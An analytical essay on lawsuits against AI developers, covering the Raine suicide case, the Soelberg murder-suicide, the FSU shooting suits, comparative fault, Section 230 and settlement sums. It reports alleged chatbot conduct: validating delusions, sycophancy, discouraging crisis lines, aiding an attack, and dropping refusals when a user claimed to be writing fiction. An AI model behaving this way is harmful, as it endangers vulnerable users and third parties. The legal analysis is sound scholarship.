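According to the family's lawyers, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman estimated in September 2025 that about 1,500 people a week who had probably discussed suicide with ChatGPT still went on to kill themselves. The estimate could help either side. It makes such deaths easy to foresee, but ChatGPT has so many users that a great many of these people would have died without it, so the estimate can't be used to prove that ChatGPT caused any particular death.

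### Misuse and the terms of use

In a passage quoted by Futurism, OpenAI also argued that Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" caused or contributed to the harm. Davies (2025) reported in *OpenAI denies ChatGPT caused teenager’s suicide, claims 16-year-old misused chatbot* that OpenAI said Adam should not have used ChatGPT without a parent's consent and should not have bypassed its protective measures.

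In California, misuse defeats a product claim completely only if it was so extraordinary that the maker couldn't reasonably have foreseen it and jurors should therefore treat it as the sole cause of the harm. It is not extraordinary for teenagers to use a chatbot without asking their parents, or for a distressed user to give a false reason for a question. OpenAI had thought of both, since it wrote rules against them. Edelson replied that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

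The bypassing argument deserves more weight than the consent argument. A safeguard that users must work hard to get around does much of what a reasonable design should do, but if the model drops its refusal as soon as a user claims to be writing a story, that weakness looks like part of the defect. Jurors can test this by counting the attempts Adam needed and reading what ChatGPT wrote after each one.

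Foreseeable misuse can still reduce the damages. Since the 1970s California has let jurors divide responsibility by percentage, in strict liability cases as well as negligence cases. OpenAI therefore doesn't have to prove that Adam's acts were the only cause of the harm. It would owe less if jurors assigned him a share of the responsibility.

### When the victim never used the chatbot

In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former tech worker in Connecticut, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Both estates have sued OpenAI, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. First County Bank, the executor of Adams's estate, sued in state court in San Francisco, and its case is now one of the coordinated ChatGPT cases. Emily Lyons sued in federal court on behalf of Soelberg's estate.

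Lyons alleges that, over hundreds of hours, ChatGPT confirmed Soelberg's belief that his family was spying on him and eventually convinced him that his mother was trying to kill him. If that is true, the intervening-act argument is weaker than in most suicide cases, because it's hard to call Soelberg's decision independent of ChatGPT when it depended on a false belief that ChatGPT had helped to create.

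When Judge Seeborg let the federal case continue in April 2026, he explained why the two suits might end differently. He noted, in a passage quoted in Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*, that a design could encourage delusions in a way that caused Soelberg's suicide but not his mother's death. He added that failure to warn depends on what OpenAI knew or should have known, and that the risk to a user may differ from the risk to other people. Evidence that some users were suicidal therefore might not prove that OpenAI should have expected violence against others.

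The Florida State University suits depend on a different kind of reply. The shooting in April 2025 killed two people and wounded six. Prosecutors say that ChatGPT advised the accused gunman, Phoenix Ikner, on weapons and on the time and place of the attack (Fortune, 2026). Vandana Joshi, whose husband Tiru Chabba was killed, sued in a Florida federal court in May 2026, and OpenAI denied wrongdoing. *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI* (Cross, 2026) reports that a survivor, Reese Gourley, brought another suit in August.

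Joshi alleges that OpenAI should have realised from the combination of Ikner's messages that mass casualties would follow, according to LegalReader's *Family of FSU Shooting Victim Files Lawsuit Against OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026). CyberScoop quotes the complaint as calling ChatGPT's unsafe condition a "substantial factor" in the harm. In its September motion to dismiss, OpenAI argued that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* describes Joshi's later reply to the company's free speech defence. No ruling on the motion had been reported by early December.

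OpenAI's argument about warnings is fairly strong. The leading case is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, which the Supreme Court of California decided in 1976. A patient told his psychologist that he planned to kill a young woman. He didn't name her, but the psychologist could easily have identified her. Campus police briefly detained the patient and let him go, and he later killed her. The court held that a therapist who finds, or should find, that a patient seriously threatens someone must take reasonable care to protect that person.

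OpenAI isn't a therapist, and Joshi's husband wasn't an identifiable target. In 1991 a Florida appeals court also refused to adopt *Tarasoff* even for psychiatrists, though the legislature has since required them to report certain threats to the police. But Joshi doesn't need a duty to warn if she can show that ChatGPT shouldn't have given the answers at all. Florida recognises a duty of care when a defendant's own conduct creates a foreseeable risk, and Judge Conway found a duty in *Garcia* on that basis. On that theory, OpenAI only had to foresee that somebody, not Ikner in particular, would ask ChatGPT for help with an attack, and any developer can foresee that.

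Causation may then be Joshi's biggest problem. The accused gunman may have intended the attack anyway, and he could have found general information about weapons elsewhere. Advice about time and place could matter more if it led him to where her husband was.

OpenAI had clearer notice in a stalking case, where the woman who obtained the April 2026 order against her ex-boyfriend's account was an identified target who had contacted the company. According to Bloomberg Government, OpenAI told the court that it suspended the account on 8 April, when it was first informed of the situation, but Edelson, who represents the woman, claims that OpenAI had refused to act for months. If OpenAI received a credible warning that named her and did nothing, a court could compare it with the therapist in *Tarasoff*.

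### How jurors might divide the blame

The share of fault that jurors assign to the user can matter as much as whether the developer loses the case. The table shows what a developer would pay on a $10m loss if only the user and the developer are at fault.

| User's share of fault | California | Florida | States where any fault bars recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $8m | $8m | $0 |
| 40% | $6m | $6m | $0 |
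| 60% | $4m | $0 | $0 |

This lowers the payment rate in the deterrence model. If one victim in three wins and jurors put 60% of the fault on each user, a California developer pays for about 13% of the harm. Under strict liability, the $5m of safety work in the earlier example was worthwhile only if the developer expected to pay for more than 20% of the harm.

Some courts refuse to reduce damages when the defendant had a duty to protect people from themselves. In *Cowan v. Doering*, New Jersey's Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that medical staff couldn't blame a suicidal patient for the self-destructive act they were supposed to prevent. Families could use that argument if they first establish that a chatbot developer has a similar duty, but *Nally* makes that duty harder to establish in California.

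When the victim is a stranger, state law decides whether the attacker's share of the fault reduces what the developer owes. In *Merrill Crossings v. McDonald*, a 1997 case about a man shot in a Walmart car park, Florida's Supreme Court did not let careless businesses shift part of the fault to the gunman. In California, by contrast, jurors can assign most of the fault to a violent criminal, and the careless defendant then pays only its own share of losses such as grief and lost companionship. Such losses would probably make up most of the damages for the death of Adams, who was 83, so the estate might recover little from OpenAI even if it wins.

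Jurors may also want to blame the chatbot itself. California's AB 316, which took effect in January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used the AI from raising this as a defence. Developers can still raise more useful defences by disputing causation and foreseeability or arguing that somebody else was at fault.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how jurors reassign blame when they can't put it on the AI. They recruited 199 Americans online and gave each two of four invented cases: a fake kidnapping, a weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and a loss of business data. Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the person who used the AI, the company that deployed it and the AI system. Then the researchers told them that an AI can't legally be at fault, and asked them to divide the fault again without it.

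At first, 36% of participants blamed the AI in at least one case. When they could no longer blame the AI, they often didn't shift all of its share to the company. In 71 of the 97 responses that had blamed the AI (73%), some of that blame moved to the victim, the user or both. One participant had assigned 10% of the blame to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. In the second round, this participant raised the victim's share to 25% and the user's to 45%, and lowered the company's to 30%.

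The 73% figure is based on the assumption that the company should inherit all of the AI's blame. That's fair if the AI is the company's product, but some of these participants just increased everyone's share in proportion. When the researchers allowed for that, blame still moved away from the company in 26 of 95 responses (27%).

The weight-loss case is uncomfortably similar to *Raine*. The AI had recommended seeing a doctor, and participants assigned the victim 64% of the fault on average. That figure isn't a forecast, because the researchers wrote the case so that the victim was about half to blame and the company hardly at all. But it suggests that OpenAI's 100 referrals could persuade jurors.

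The study has other limits as a guide to what will happen to OpenAI. None of the cases involved suicide or deliberate violence, and a single company represented both the AI's deployer and its developer. The participants also decided alone, whereas real jurors hear from lawyers and argue with one another.

Nguyen and colleagues also told some participants about rules under which a small change in percentages would make a large difference to the money. Only 10 of 258 responses crossed the relevant threshold. The researchers therefore propose making careless deployers and users jointly liable, so that a victim can collect the full award from whichever can pay. The European Union's new product liability directive, which covers products released from 9 December 2026, already does this when several businesses are liable for the same damage. Neither rule would help a family whose relative is blamed.

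### Does watching for danger make a developer liable?

The 377 messages that OpenAI's systems allegedly detected are some of the most damaging evidence in *Raine*. That evidence wouldn't exist if OpenAI had never built a classifier to detect them, so a developer might conclude that it is legally safer not to monitor for such messages.

Suppose that 100 users a year suffer serious harm, and that without monitoring the developer has to pay in 10 of those cases. Monitoring would prevent 30 of the injuries, but it would also create records that help the other 70 victims, and 14 of them would win. The developer would then pay for four more injuries than before, even though fewer people were harmed. This problem arises whenever monitoring increases a victim's chance of winning by a larger factor than it reduces the number of victims.

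The rule that a company is responsible for what it should have known can reverse this result. If courts treated failure to monitor as careless, 25 of the 100 victims might win against a developer that doesn't monitor, and monitoring would become the cheaper choice. Turning off a classifier also doesn't make the danger unforeseeable, because OpenAI would still know that many users discuss suicide, even if it didn't know which ones.

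In *Raine*, the family alleges that OpenAI tested GPT-4o's safety almost entirely with single questions, and that the model scored perfectly on handling requests for self-harm instructions. When OpenAI later tested the same model with longer conversations, the score was 73.5%. People were already having long conversations with ChatGPT, so a jury could find that a careful developer would have run the harder test before release and learned of the weakness then. This is much easier to argue once someone has run the test and published the result.

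A duty to act on every flag would be a mistake. In the earlier example, fewer than 2% of a classifier's alarms were correct, so reporting all of them to the police would expose thousands of people who were in no danger. In August 2025 OpenAI said it didn't refer self-harm cases to the police, to respect users' privacy (Los Angeles Times, 2025). A court can accept that policy and still find it careless to leave the model's replies unchanged after hundreds of flags on one account, since changing them doesn't require telling anyone about the user.

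Under California law, a therapist who makes reasonable efforts to notify both the intended victim and the police has met the duty to protect, and isn't liable if the patient attacks anyway. Chatbot developers have no equivalent protection, so a developer that monitors carefully and responds sensibly still can't be sure a jury will find that it did enough.

Developers have less incentive to avoid learning about dangers when they face strict liability design claims, because *Barker* lets jurors use hindsight, so a developer gains little by not having known about the danger. The incentive is strongest for punitive damages, which in California can require proof that the company consciously disregarded people's safety.

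## Whether Section 230 protects generated text

Online services in the 1990s had a similar reason not to look for harmful content. In 1995 a New York judge treated Prodigy, an early online service, as the publisher of a user's defamatory post, partly because the company screened its message boards for offensive material. A company that screened nothing would have faced less risk of liability. Congress passed Section 230 the next year to remove that incentive, at a time when almost everything on such services came from human users.

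Courts have not settled whether Section 230 also covers what a model writes. If it does, a developer could defeat both negligence and product liability claims without showing that its design was safe.

### The statute's three requirements

The main rule, subsection (c)(1) of the U.S. Code's *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*, bars courts from treating the provider of an "interactive computer service" as the "publisher or speaker" of information from "another information content provider". Congress defined an information content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development of information". The rule overrides state law, including nearly all the tort law in these cases, but not federal criminal law.

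Courts have turned the rule into a test with three requirements:

1. The defendant provides or uses an interactive computer service.
2. The claim treats the defendant as the publisher or speaker of some information.
3. Someone else provided that information.

The defendant has to meet all three conditions. OpenAI probably meets the first, because Congress defined "interactive computer service" to include services that let many users reach a computer server. The third, that someone else provided the content, is much harder for a chatbot developer to meet. Several parties can be responsible for the same words, so OpenAI would have to show that it had no part in creating or developing ChatGPT's reply, not just that the user's prompt contributed to it.

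### Helping to create the content

Roommates.com matched people looking for shared housing. It made users state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, and fair housing groups sued it for discrimination. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 didn't protect the company for those answers because it had contributed materially to what was allegedly illegal about them. *Section 230 After ‘@Grok Is This True?’* (Villanueva, 2026) explains that the company kept its protection for the site's open box for additional comments because it hadn't told users what to write there.

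The court also said that a website can correct the spelling in a user's message without becoming responsible for the message. But if a user writes that somebody did not steal an artwork and the website deletes the word "not", the website has created the libel.

Material contribution is therefore more than any contribution at all. The defendant has to have helped create whatever makes the content unlawful.

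### Suing over the design instead

Plaintiffs can also argue that their claim has nothing to do with publishing. *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021) concerned a Snapchat filter that showed how fast a user was moving. Many young users believed that Snapchat would reward them for going over 100 miles an hour, and the parents of two boys who died in a high-speed crash sued over the filter's design. The Ninth Circuit let the suit proceed because the parents were suing Snap as the maker of a dangerous product. Snap could have removed the filter without changing anything its users posted.

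Section 230 can bar a claim even if the plaintiff calls it a design defect claim. In October 2025 a Delaware judge held that the law barred a set of claims against Snap, Apple and Verizon, including one for design defect, because each depended on material that a predator had created. *Section 230 Preempts Predator Access Claims Against Apple, Snap, and Verizon*, on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes the ruling.

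Families suing over a chatbot's own words may not need *Lemmon*, since they can argue that nobody else wrote those words. *Lemmon* matters more for claims that the developer ignored what the user wrote. In the Ninth Circuit's *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), Judge Jacqueline Nguyen repeated the rule that Section 230 bars a claim if the alleged duty would require a company to "monitor third-party content". OpenAI could argue that a duty to watch for signs of suicide is a duty to monitor its users' messages. That argument looks weak, because Adam Raine's parents complain about how ChatGPT responded to his messages, not that OpenAI published them to anyone.

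The Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, has given plaintiffs another way around Section 230. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), TikTok's algorithm had shown a ten-year-old girl a video of the "Blackout Challenge", in which people choke themselves until they pass out. She died trying it. Another user had made the video, but the court held that recommending it was TikTok's own expression, so Section 230 didn't cover the recommendation. Other appeals courts disagree. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) contrasts *Anderson* with a 2019 Second Circuit decision that protected Facebook's algorithm even when it suggested Hamas content.

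If choosing a video is a company's own expression, as *Anderson* held, composing a reply surely is too. A court that followed *Anderson* could easily reject a chatbot developer's Section 230 defence. But the same ruling would strengthen the developer's other main defence, the First Amendment, which protects a company's own expression.

### Four kinds of output

How the third requirement applies to a chatbot's text depends on how the chatbot produced it. Suppose a chatbot falsely tells someone that a local doctor was convicted of fraud.

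| Output | Who provided the false accusation? | Section 230 protection |
|---|---|---|
| Free generation | The developer, through its model | Weak |
| Summary of retrieved pages | The page's author, unless the summary introduced the error | Depends on the error |
| Verbatim quotation | The page's author | Strong |
| Edit of the user's own text | The user, unless the edit introduced the accusation | Depends on the edit |

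In free generation, the model writes the accusation itself. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023), in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, note that models like ChatGPT generally don't copy particular works and can make false claims that appear nowhere in their training data. Most of the replies in the suicide cases were also freely generated. For example, GPT-4o told Alice Carrier that crisis lines can feel dangerous in response to her message, but she didn't write the reply.

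A summary is harder to classify. If a newspaper wrongly reported that the doctor was convicted and the chatbot summarised the article faithfully, the newspaper provided the false information. If the article reported an acquittal and the chatbot changed it to a conviction, the developer is responsible for the error. The Fourth Circuit took a similar approach in *Henderson v. The Source for Public Data* (2022), which involved a different Henderson. According to Villanueva, the court refused to protect a company whose own processing of public records had allegedly made them inaccurate.

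Section 230 is most likely to protect generated text that quotes a source verbatim. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), a Google search result had put a man's name next to the words "indecency with a child", which came from an unrelated case on the same web page. The Sixth Circuit protected Google because someone else had written the text. In *Section 230 protected social media companies from legal responsibility for misinformation* (Nolan, 2025), Fordham law professor Chinmayi Sharma says that immunity often survives when AI pulls out quotations or snippets as a search engine does. The quotation has to be real, though, and Henderson and colleagues found that models also invent quotations and attribute them to reputable newspapers.

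Whether Section 230 protects a chatbot's edit of a user's text depends on what the chatbot changed. If a user calls a doctor a fraudster and asks for better grammar, the accusation is still the user's. If the user wrote only that the doctor was under investigation, and the chatbot's livelier version says she was convicted, the chatbot seems to have added the accusation, like an editor who deletes the "not" from "she did not commit fraud." The most difficult case is a user who asks for a false accusation and gets what he asked for, but in the chatbot's words.

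### The arguments for and against protection

The argument against protection starts with the statute's words "in whole or in part". Developers choose the training data, reward some answers over others and run the software that produces the reply. When OpenAI explained the GPT-4o rollback, it said that changes in how it rewarded the model had probably made it more sycophantic. It is hard to see how a company could, after saying this, deny any part in developing the replies.

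Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230, both said in 2023 that it doesn't cover text a chatbot creates, though judges don't have to follow what legislators say about a law decades later. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested the same that February, when the Supreme Court heard argument in *Gonzalez v. Google*. The law's definition of a service provider includes companies whose software can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content", and Gorsuch suggested that AI does more than this when it generates poetry or polemics. But he was assuming the point so he could ask about recommendations, and the Court later decided the case without interpreting Section 230.

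The purpose of Section 230 also counts against protecting generated text. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026), which defends the statute, says it aims to put liability on the person who created the unlawful content, whom the victim can still sue. When a chatbot encourages a suicide, there is usually no such person, because the only candidate besides the chatbot's developer is the user who died.

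Developers have a serious argument that Section 230 protects generated text, because a language model learns its facts and phrases from text that other people wrote and produces nothing until a user prompts it. Courts have often protected algorithms that apply the same neutral rules to everyone's content. Nolan reports the argument that an AI might qualify too if its output depends only on neutral processing of a user's input. Congress also expected services to transform the content they received, since the statute's definition of those services includes software that can "translate" content. Few people would blame a translator for the author's libel, even though every word of the translation is new.

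The translation argument is the best one for protection, and it works well for faithful summaries. It fails for most conversations because a translator has to preserve somebody else's meaning, and GPT-4o wasn't conveying anybody else's message to Alice. The definition also determines only who counts as a service provider, and a company can be a service provider and still be responsible for the information in dispute.

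Henderson and colleagues argue that Section 230 protection depends on how a system produces its text, so they reject both blanket immunity and broad liability. They analyse separately a basic pretrained model, a system limited to quotations, one that retrieves documents and one trained on human feedback. This approach fits the statute best, since the third requirement concerns particular pieces of information. Its drawback is that a judge may need evidence about how a system works before deciding whether the defence applies. In the injury cases, though, it may lead to much the same result as no protection at all, because the replies at issue are mostly freely generated.

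### What courts have decided

Crowell & Moring wrote in August 2026 that courts had yet to decide whether Section 230 is a defence to claims over products that use generative AI to evaluate, transform or summarise content. Judge Conway's ruling in *Garcia* did not address the defence, as Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Order Can’t Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* (2026) points out, although some commentary says the ruling rejected it. A researcher who worked on the case told Nolan that Character.AI hadn't raised the defence.

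The closest rulings concern advertisements. In *Bouck v. Meta Platforms*, investors lost money on a Chinese penny stock after clicking on fraudulent ads on Facebook and Instagram. Meta offers advertisers a generative AI tool that rewrites their ads and adds images. The plaintiffs alleged that the scammers used this and other Meta tools to run at least 86 versions of ads featuring a respected Wall Street analyst.

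In March 2026 Judge Seeborg refused to dismiss the case under Section 230. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* (2026) reproduces his account of an experiment in which a Reuters journalist asked Meta's AI tool for an ad about making 10% a week. The tool used that line and generated new ones, such as "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" Seeborg accepted that the tool needed the scammers' inspiration, but wrote that "that language is still the creation of Meta".

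He relied partly on *Forrest v. Meta Platforms* (2024), in which scammers had impersonated a businessman to sell sham cryptocurrency investments. The judge in that case also found a factual dispute about Meta's part in making the ads. Neither ruling established that Meta was responsible.

On the day of the *Bouck* ruling, Seeborg dismissed a very similar suit, *Suddeth v. Meta Platforms*, because those plaintiffs objected to the way Meta's algorithm spread the ads. *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, suggests one reading of *Bouck*, in which Section 230 covers material that a model repeats verbatim but not anything new it writes. If other judges adopt that reading, chatbot developers will lose the defence for most of what their models produce.

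The *Bouck* plaintiffs still lost in June. If Meta had helped write false statements that persuaded people to buy shares, the suit was about securities fraud, and a federal statute barred the state-law claims. That statute doesn't apply to families suing over a death, but the First Amendment poses a similar problem for them. The more they stress that ChatGPT's words came from OpenAI, the easier it is for OpenAI to call those words its own speech.

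Seeborg is also the judge in the federal suit by Stein-Erik Soelberg's estate, so *Bouck* may be a good guide to how he would treat a Section 230 defence there. His reasoning about what Meta knew may matter as much. Meta argued that it hadn't known what the ads contained because it relied heavily on software to review them. Seeborg replied that Meta had chosen to use that software and therefore couldn't claim ignorance. If courts apply the same reasoning to OpenAI's classifiers, the 377 flagged messages in *Raine* become evidence of what the company knew. Goldman's blog calls Seeborg's treatment of the question superficial, and it would be risky to rely heavily on it.

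Google didn't raise Section 230 when the activist Robby Starbuck sued it over 22 false statements by its AI products, including invented accusations of sexual assault. It argued instead that he hadn't adequately alleged damages, publication to anyone else, or actual malice (knowing that a statement is false or recklessly disregarding whether it is). In *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Adams (2026) rejected all three arguments in July and let the case proceed in Delaware. Her opinion doesn't mention Section 230. Google hasn't conceded that it lacks Section 230 protection, but it has relied on the law for years, so its lawyers may have doubted that the defense would work here.

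OpenAI also won an earlier defamation case, *Walters v. OpenAI*, without using the Section 230 defence. Tran (2026), in *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?*, thinks companies avoid the defence because a judge might rule that AI output isn't speech, and they would then lose their First Amendment protection too. The greater danger seems to be that a developer using Section 230 has to say the words belong to someone else, which makes it awkward to claim them as its own expression.

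OpenAI listed Section 230 among its defences to the Raine family's suit in November 2025, The Verge reported, though no judge appears to have ruled on that defence. Tran's statement in April 2026 that nobody had materially raised Section 230 in a case about AI-generated text is therefore a little too strong.

Lawsuits over sexualised images may produce a decision sooner. Three teenagers from Tennessee sued xAI in March, alleging that its chatbot Grok had turned their photographs into child sexual abuse material (Miller, *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits*, 2026). Four other people have brought a proposed class action in San José. Users could tag Grok under a photograph on X and ask it to edit the picture, and the result would appear publicly in reply (KQED, *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit*, 2026).

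Grok made these images by editing other people's pictures at a user's request, so xAI could argue that the user supplied the illegal idea and Grok was only a tool. That argument would probably fail under *Bouck*, because Grok created the part of the image that made it abusive. The early disputes in San José have been about other issues, including whether the plaintiffs can remain anonymous and whether to move the case to Texas.

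### The Ninth Circuit's ruling of August 2026

A developer with a good Section 230 defence may still have to go through a long lawsuit before the defence helps it. In the federal social media cases, Judge Gonzalez Rogers ruled that Section 230 barred some of the claims but not others. Meta asked the Ninth Circuit to review her decision immediately, but on 10 August 2026 the court held in *People v. Meta* that it had no power to do so yet.

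Defendants in federal court can appeal before trial to protect an immunity from suit, which is a right to avoid trial, because a later appeal would come too late. In Nguyen, the court held that Section 230 provides only a defence to liability, which an appeals court can still enforce after trial.

Meta relied on a sentence in the statute that begins "No cause of action may be brought". Nguyen read it as a rule about which state laws Section 230 overrides. She pointed out that Congress uses much plainer language when it wants to spare someone a trial, as in a law that makes certain people "immune from suit and liability". The Tenth Circuit had also concluded, in 2016, that Section 230 does not give immunity from suit. Nguyen added that applying the defence means examining the facts of each claim, so an appeals court can't easily separate it from the rest of the case.

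Her reading of the text is persuasive, but it makes the defence less valuable. In *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, Cope (2026) warns that companies less wealthy than Meta will have to pay for lawsuits that Section 230 ought to end. Techdirt quotes the *Roommates.com* court's fear that websites would face "death by ten thousand duck-bites". The court also refused to delay Meta's first federal trial, and jury selection was due to begin two days later, according to The Next Web's *The Ninth Circuit let 2,400 addiction lawsuits proceed without touching Section 230* (2026).

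Under the ruling, trial judges can still dismiss a case at the start, as Seeborg did in *Suddeth*. In April the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of a suit over anti-Rohingya posts on Facebook (Mealey's, *9th Circuit Affirms Dismissal Of Class Suit Against Meta Over Facebook Content*, 2026). A company loses its chance to end a case early only when the trial judge rejects the defence and refuses permission for an early appeal. This is likely to happen to chatbot developers, because the law is unsettled and judges will often want evidence about how the model produced its reply.

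Suppose a developer is certain to win on Section 230, but only after spending $3m on a trial and an appeal. It would save money by settling for anything less than $3m. So even where Section 230 applies, it doesn't always reduce the payment rate to zero.

The ruling binds federal courts in California, including the one hearing the Soelberg estate's case. If xAI succeeds in moving its case to Texas, the ruling wouldn't bind the court there. The coordinated ChatGPT cases are in state court, where OpenAI could ask a higher court to intervene early, but that court could decline.

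### What each outcome would reward

If courts decided that Section 230 covers everything a chatbot writes, developers' incentives would be much like those after a successful First Amendment defence. Claims about age checks and session limits might survive under *Lemmon*, but claims about sycophancy would probably fail. If courts decided that Section 230 covers no generated text, developers would have a reason to reduce harmful replies by whatever method worked best, provided plaintiffs could also overcome a First Amendment defence and prove causation.

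A case-by-case rule would encourage developers to have their models quote existing text instead of composing answers. That might improve responses if a model quoted a hospital's website to answer a medical question, or a crisis organisation's text to respond to a suicidal user. But the developer might be equally well protected if its chatbot accurately quoted a suicide method from an online forum, which would reduce its legal risk without making the user safer.

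Protecting developers for staying neutral would be the worst rule for safety. Crowell & Moring advise companies that want to keep their Section 230 protection to avoid prompt design and defaults "steering outputs based on their content". Safety training steers outputs in this way, since it makes a model respond differently when the subject is suicide. Without it, a model would be more neutral and more dangerous. Henderson and colleagues note that early versions of one OpenAI model readily answered questions about how to hide self-harm.

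A neutrality rule would bring back the problem Congress tried to solve after the Prodigy case, because a developer that tried to make its model safer would lose protection that a careless developer kept. The material contribution test avoids this problem if judges apply it carefully. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests doesn't contribute to the harm in any dangerous replies it still gives, but rewarding it for flattering users may contribute to harm.

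## What claims cost developers, and who pays

A claim that gets past all these defences still has to cost the developer enough to make a safer model worth building. None of the suits over deaths linked to chatbots had reached a jury by early December 2026, so the best available figures on cost come from lawsuits against social media companies and from one chatbot developer that went bankrupt.

### The first social media verdict

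In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury in *K.G.M. v. Meta* decided that Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, had to compensate a young woman for damage to her mental health. She says that her addiction to social media began in childhood. She won in negligence, not strict liability, because the judge overseeing her group of California state-court cases had refused to treat the platforms as products. Her claim was still about design, and the jury held the companies liable for designing their services to be addictive, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026).

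The jury awarded $6m, half as compensation and half as punitive damages. It held Meta 70% responsible and YouTube 30%, so Meta owes $4.2m and YouTube $1.8m. Both companies asked the judge either to order a new trial or to override the jury because the evidence couldn't support its verdict. The judge refused in June (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*), and the companies appealed in July (Twin Cities News Talk, *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict*, 2026).

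The verdict is encouraging for chatbot plaintiffs, because jurors blamed the design even though K.G.M. had chosen to keep using the apps. It is less useful for predicting the suicide cases, because K.G.M. is alive and her lawyers didn't have to deal with the California rule that a suicide can be a superseding cause.

Meta's revenue in 2025 was about $200bn, or $4.2m roughly every eleven minutes. The verdict matters to Meta mainly because both sides use early verdicts to estimate what the remaining suits are worth. If each of the 2,400 or so addiction suits in federal court also brought $6m, the total would be $14.4bn. The real figure would probably be lower, since lawyers tend to want their strongest cases tried first and some juries will side with the companies.

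### Meta's settlement with the states

Meta settled with the states on 26 August 2026, two weeks after jury selection was due to begin in its first federal trial. It agreed to pay 47 states, the District of Columbia and several territories up to $17.1bn, according to *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B* (News From The States, 2026). *Meta will pay up to $18 billion to settle states' lawsuit* (Holt, 2026) gives a higher maximum, and *Meta agrees to settle claims with 29 states over addictive platforms* (Deese, 2026) counts fewer states.

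Even the lower maximum is about 4,000 times what Meta owes K.G.M. and about a month of Meta's revenue. Paying it doesn't settle the private suits, so Meta may also have to pay those plaintiffs.

Meta also agreed to overhaul Facebook and Instagram, including by adding time limits for teenagers. Holt reports that Meta called on YouTube and TikTok to adopt such limits too. If those platforms don't, Meta may lose some teenage users to them, as in the racing problem described earlier.

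If OpenAI's cases end in a similar deal, it might be able to comply by adding break reminders and curfews without making its models any less sycophantic.

### Eight states against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts. Florida had sued in June. The eight states allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT overly agreeable and gave it simulated compassion so that users would trust it and stay longer, and that it misled consumers about safety. They want civil penalties, damages and court orders to change how ChatGPT works, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026).

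A consumer-protection suit avoids some of the hardest parts of a tort case. To win a penalty, a state generally has to prove that the company deceived consumers or treated them unfairly. It doesn't have to prove that ChatGPT caused a particular death, so OpenAI gains little by arguing that a user had been suicidal for years. The penalty normally goes to the state, not to a bereaved family.

A civil penalty depends on the number of violations and the maximum for each one, whereas jurors in a tort case start from what the victim lost. In Arizona the maximum is $10,000 for a wilful violation. If 100,000 Arizonans read a misleading statement about ChatGPT's safety, the maximum penalty would be $1bn if a court counted each reader, but $10,000 if it counted the statement once. Iowa allows up to $40,000 per violation, but under its statute, repeating the same conduct to more than one person doesn't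 by itself make it several violations.

Tax law makes a penalty more expensive than damages of the same amount. A company can usually deduct damages it pays to an injured person, but generally not a penalty it pays to a government. At the federal rate of 21%, a dollar of deductible damages costs a profitable company 79 cents after tax, compared with a full dollar for a nondeductible penalty.

A company can avoid penalties for deception by changing what it tells people, so the orders the states want could do more to improve the models than penalties would. An order to make ChatGPT less agreeable would affect the model's behaviour whatever it cost OpenAI. Some demands go much further and would restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that they are aligned with human values. A judge may find it hard to base such an order on a law about misleading consumers.

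OpenAI may face less pressure than Meta did. Eight state attorneys general, seven of them Republicans, are suing OpenAI, while 42 took part in the 2023 litigation against Meta, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). But the article adds that the same kind of consumer-protection case has already won $942m from Meta, so a suit by even a few states could be expensive.

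### The sums compared with a frontier developer's revenue

Anthropic had revenue of $16.8bn in the third quarter of 2026, or about $183m a day, and $131bn on hand, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The table shows how long a developer with that revenue would take to bring in each sum. It includes the $1.5bn that Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay authors over copyright. That was not a safety case, but it is the largest sum in the table that an AI developer has agreed to pay.

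| Payment | Amount | Time to bring in that much revenue |
|---|---|---|
| K.G.M. verdict | $6m | 47 minutes |
| Consumer-protection awards against Meta | $942m | 5 days |
| Anthropic's copyright settlement | $1.5bn | 8 days |
| Meta's settlement with the states, at most | $17.1bn | 94 days |

Developers' revenue isn't all profit, since they spend most of it on computing. But even the largest sum in the table is only about 13% of the money Anthropic has on hand. So far, only the states have obtained an amount that would seriously affect a company of this size, and they obtained it from Meta after years of litigation.

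### A range for the ChatGPT cases

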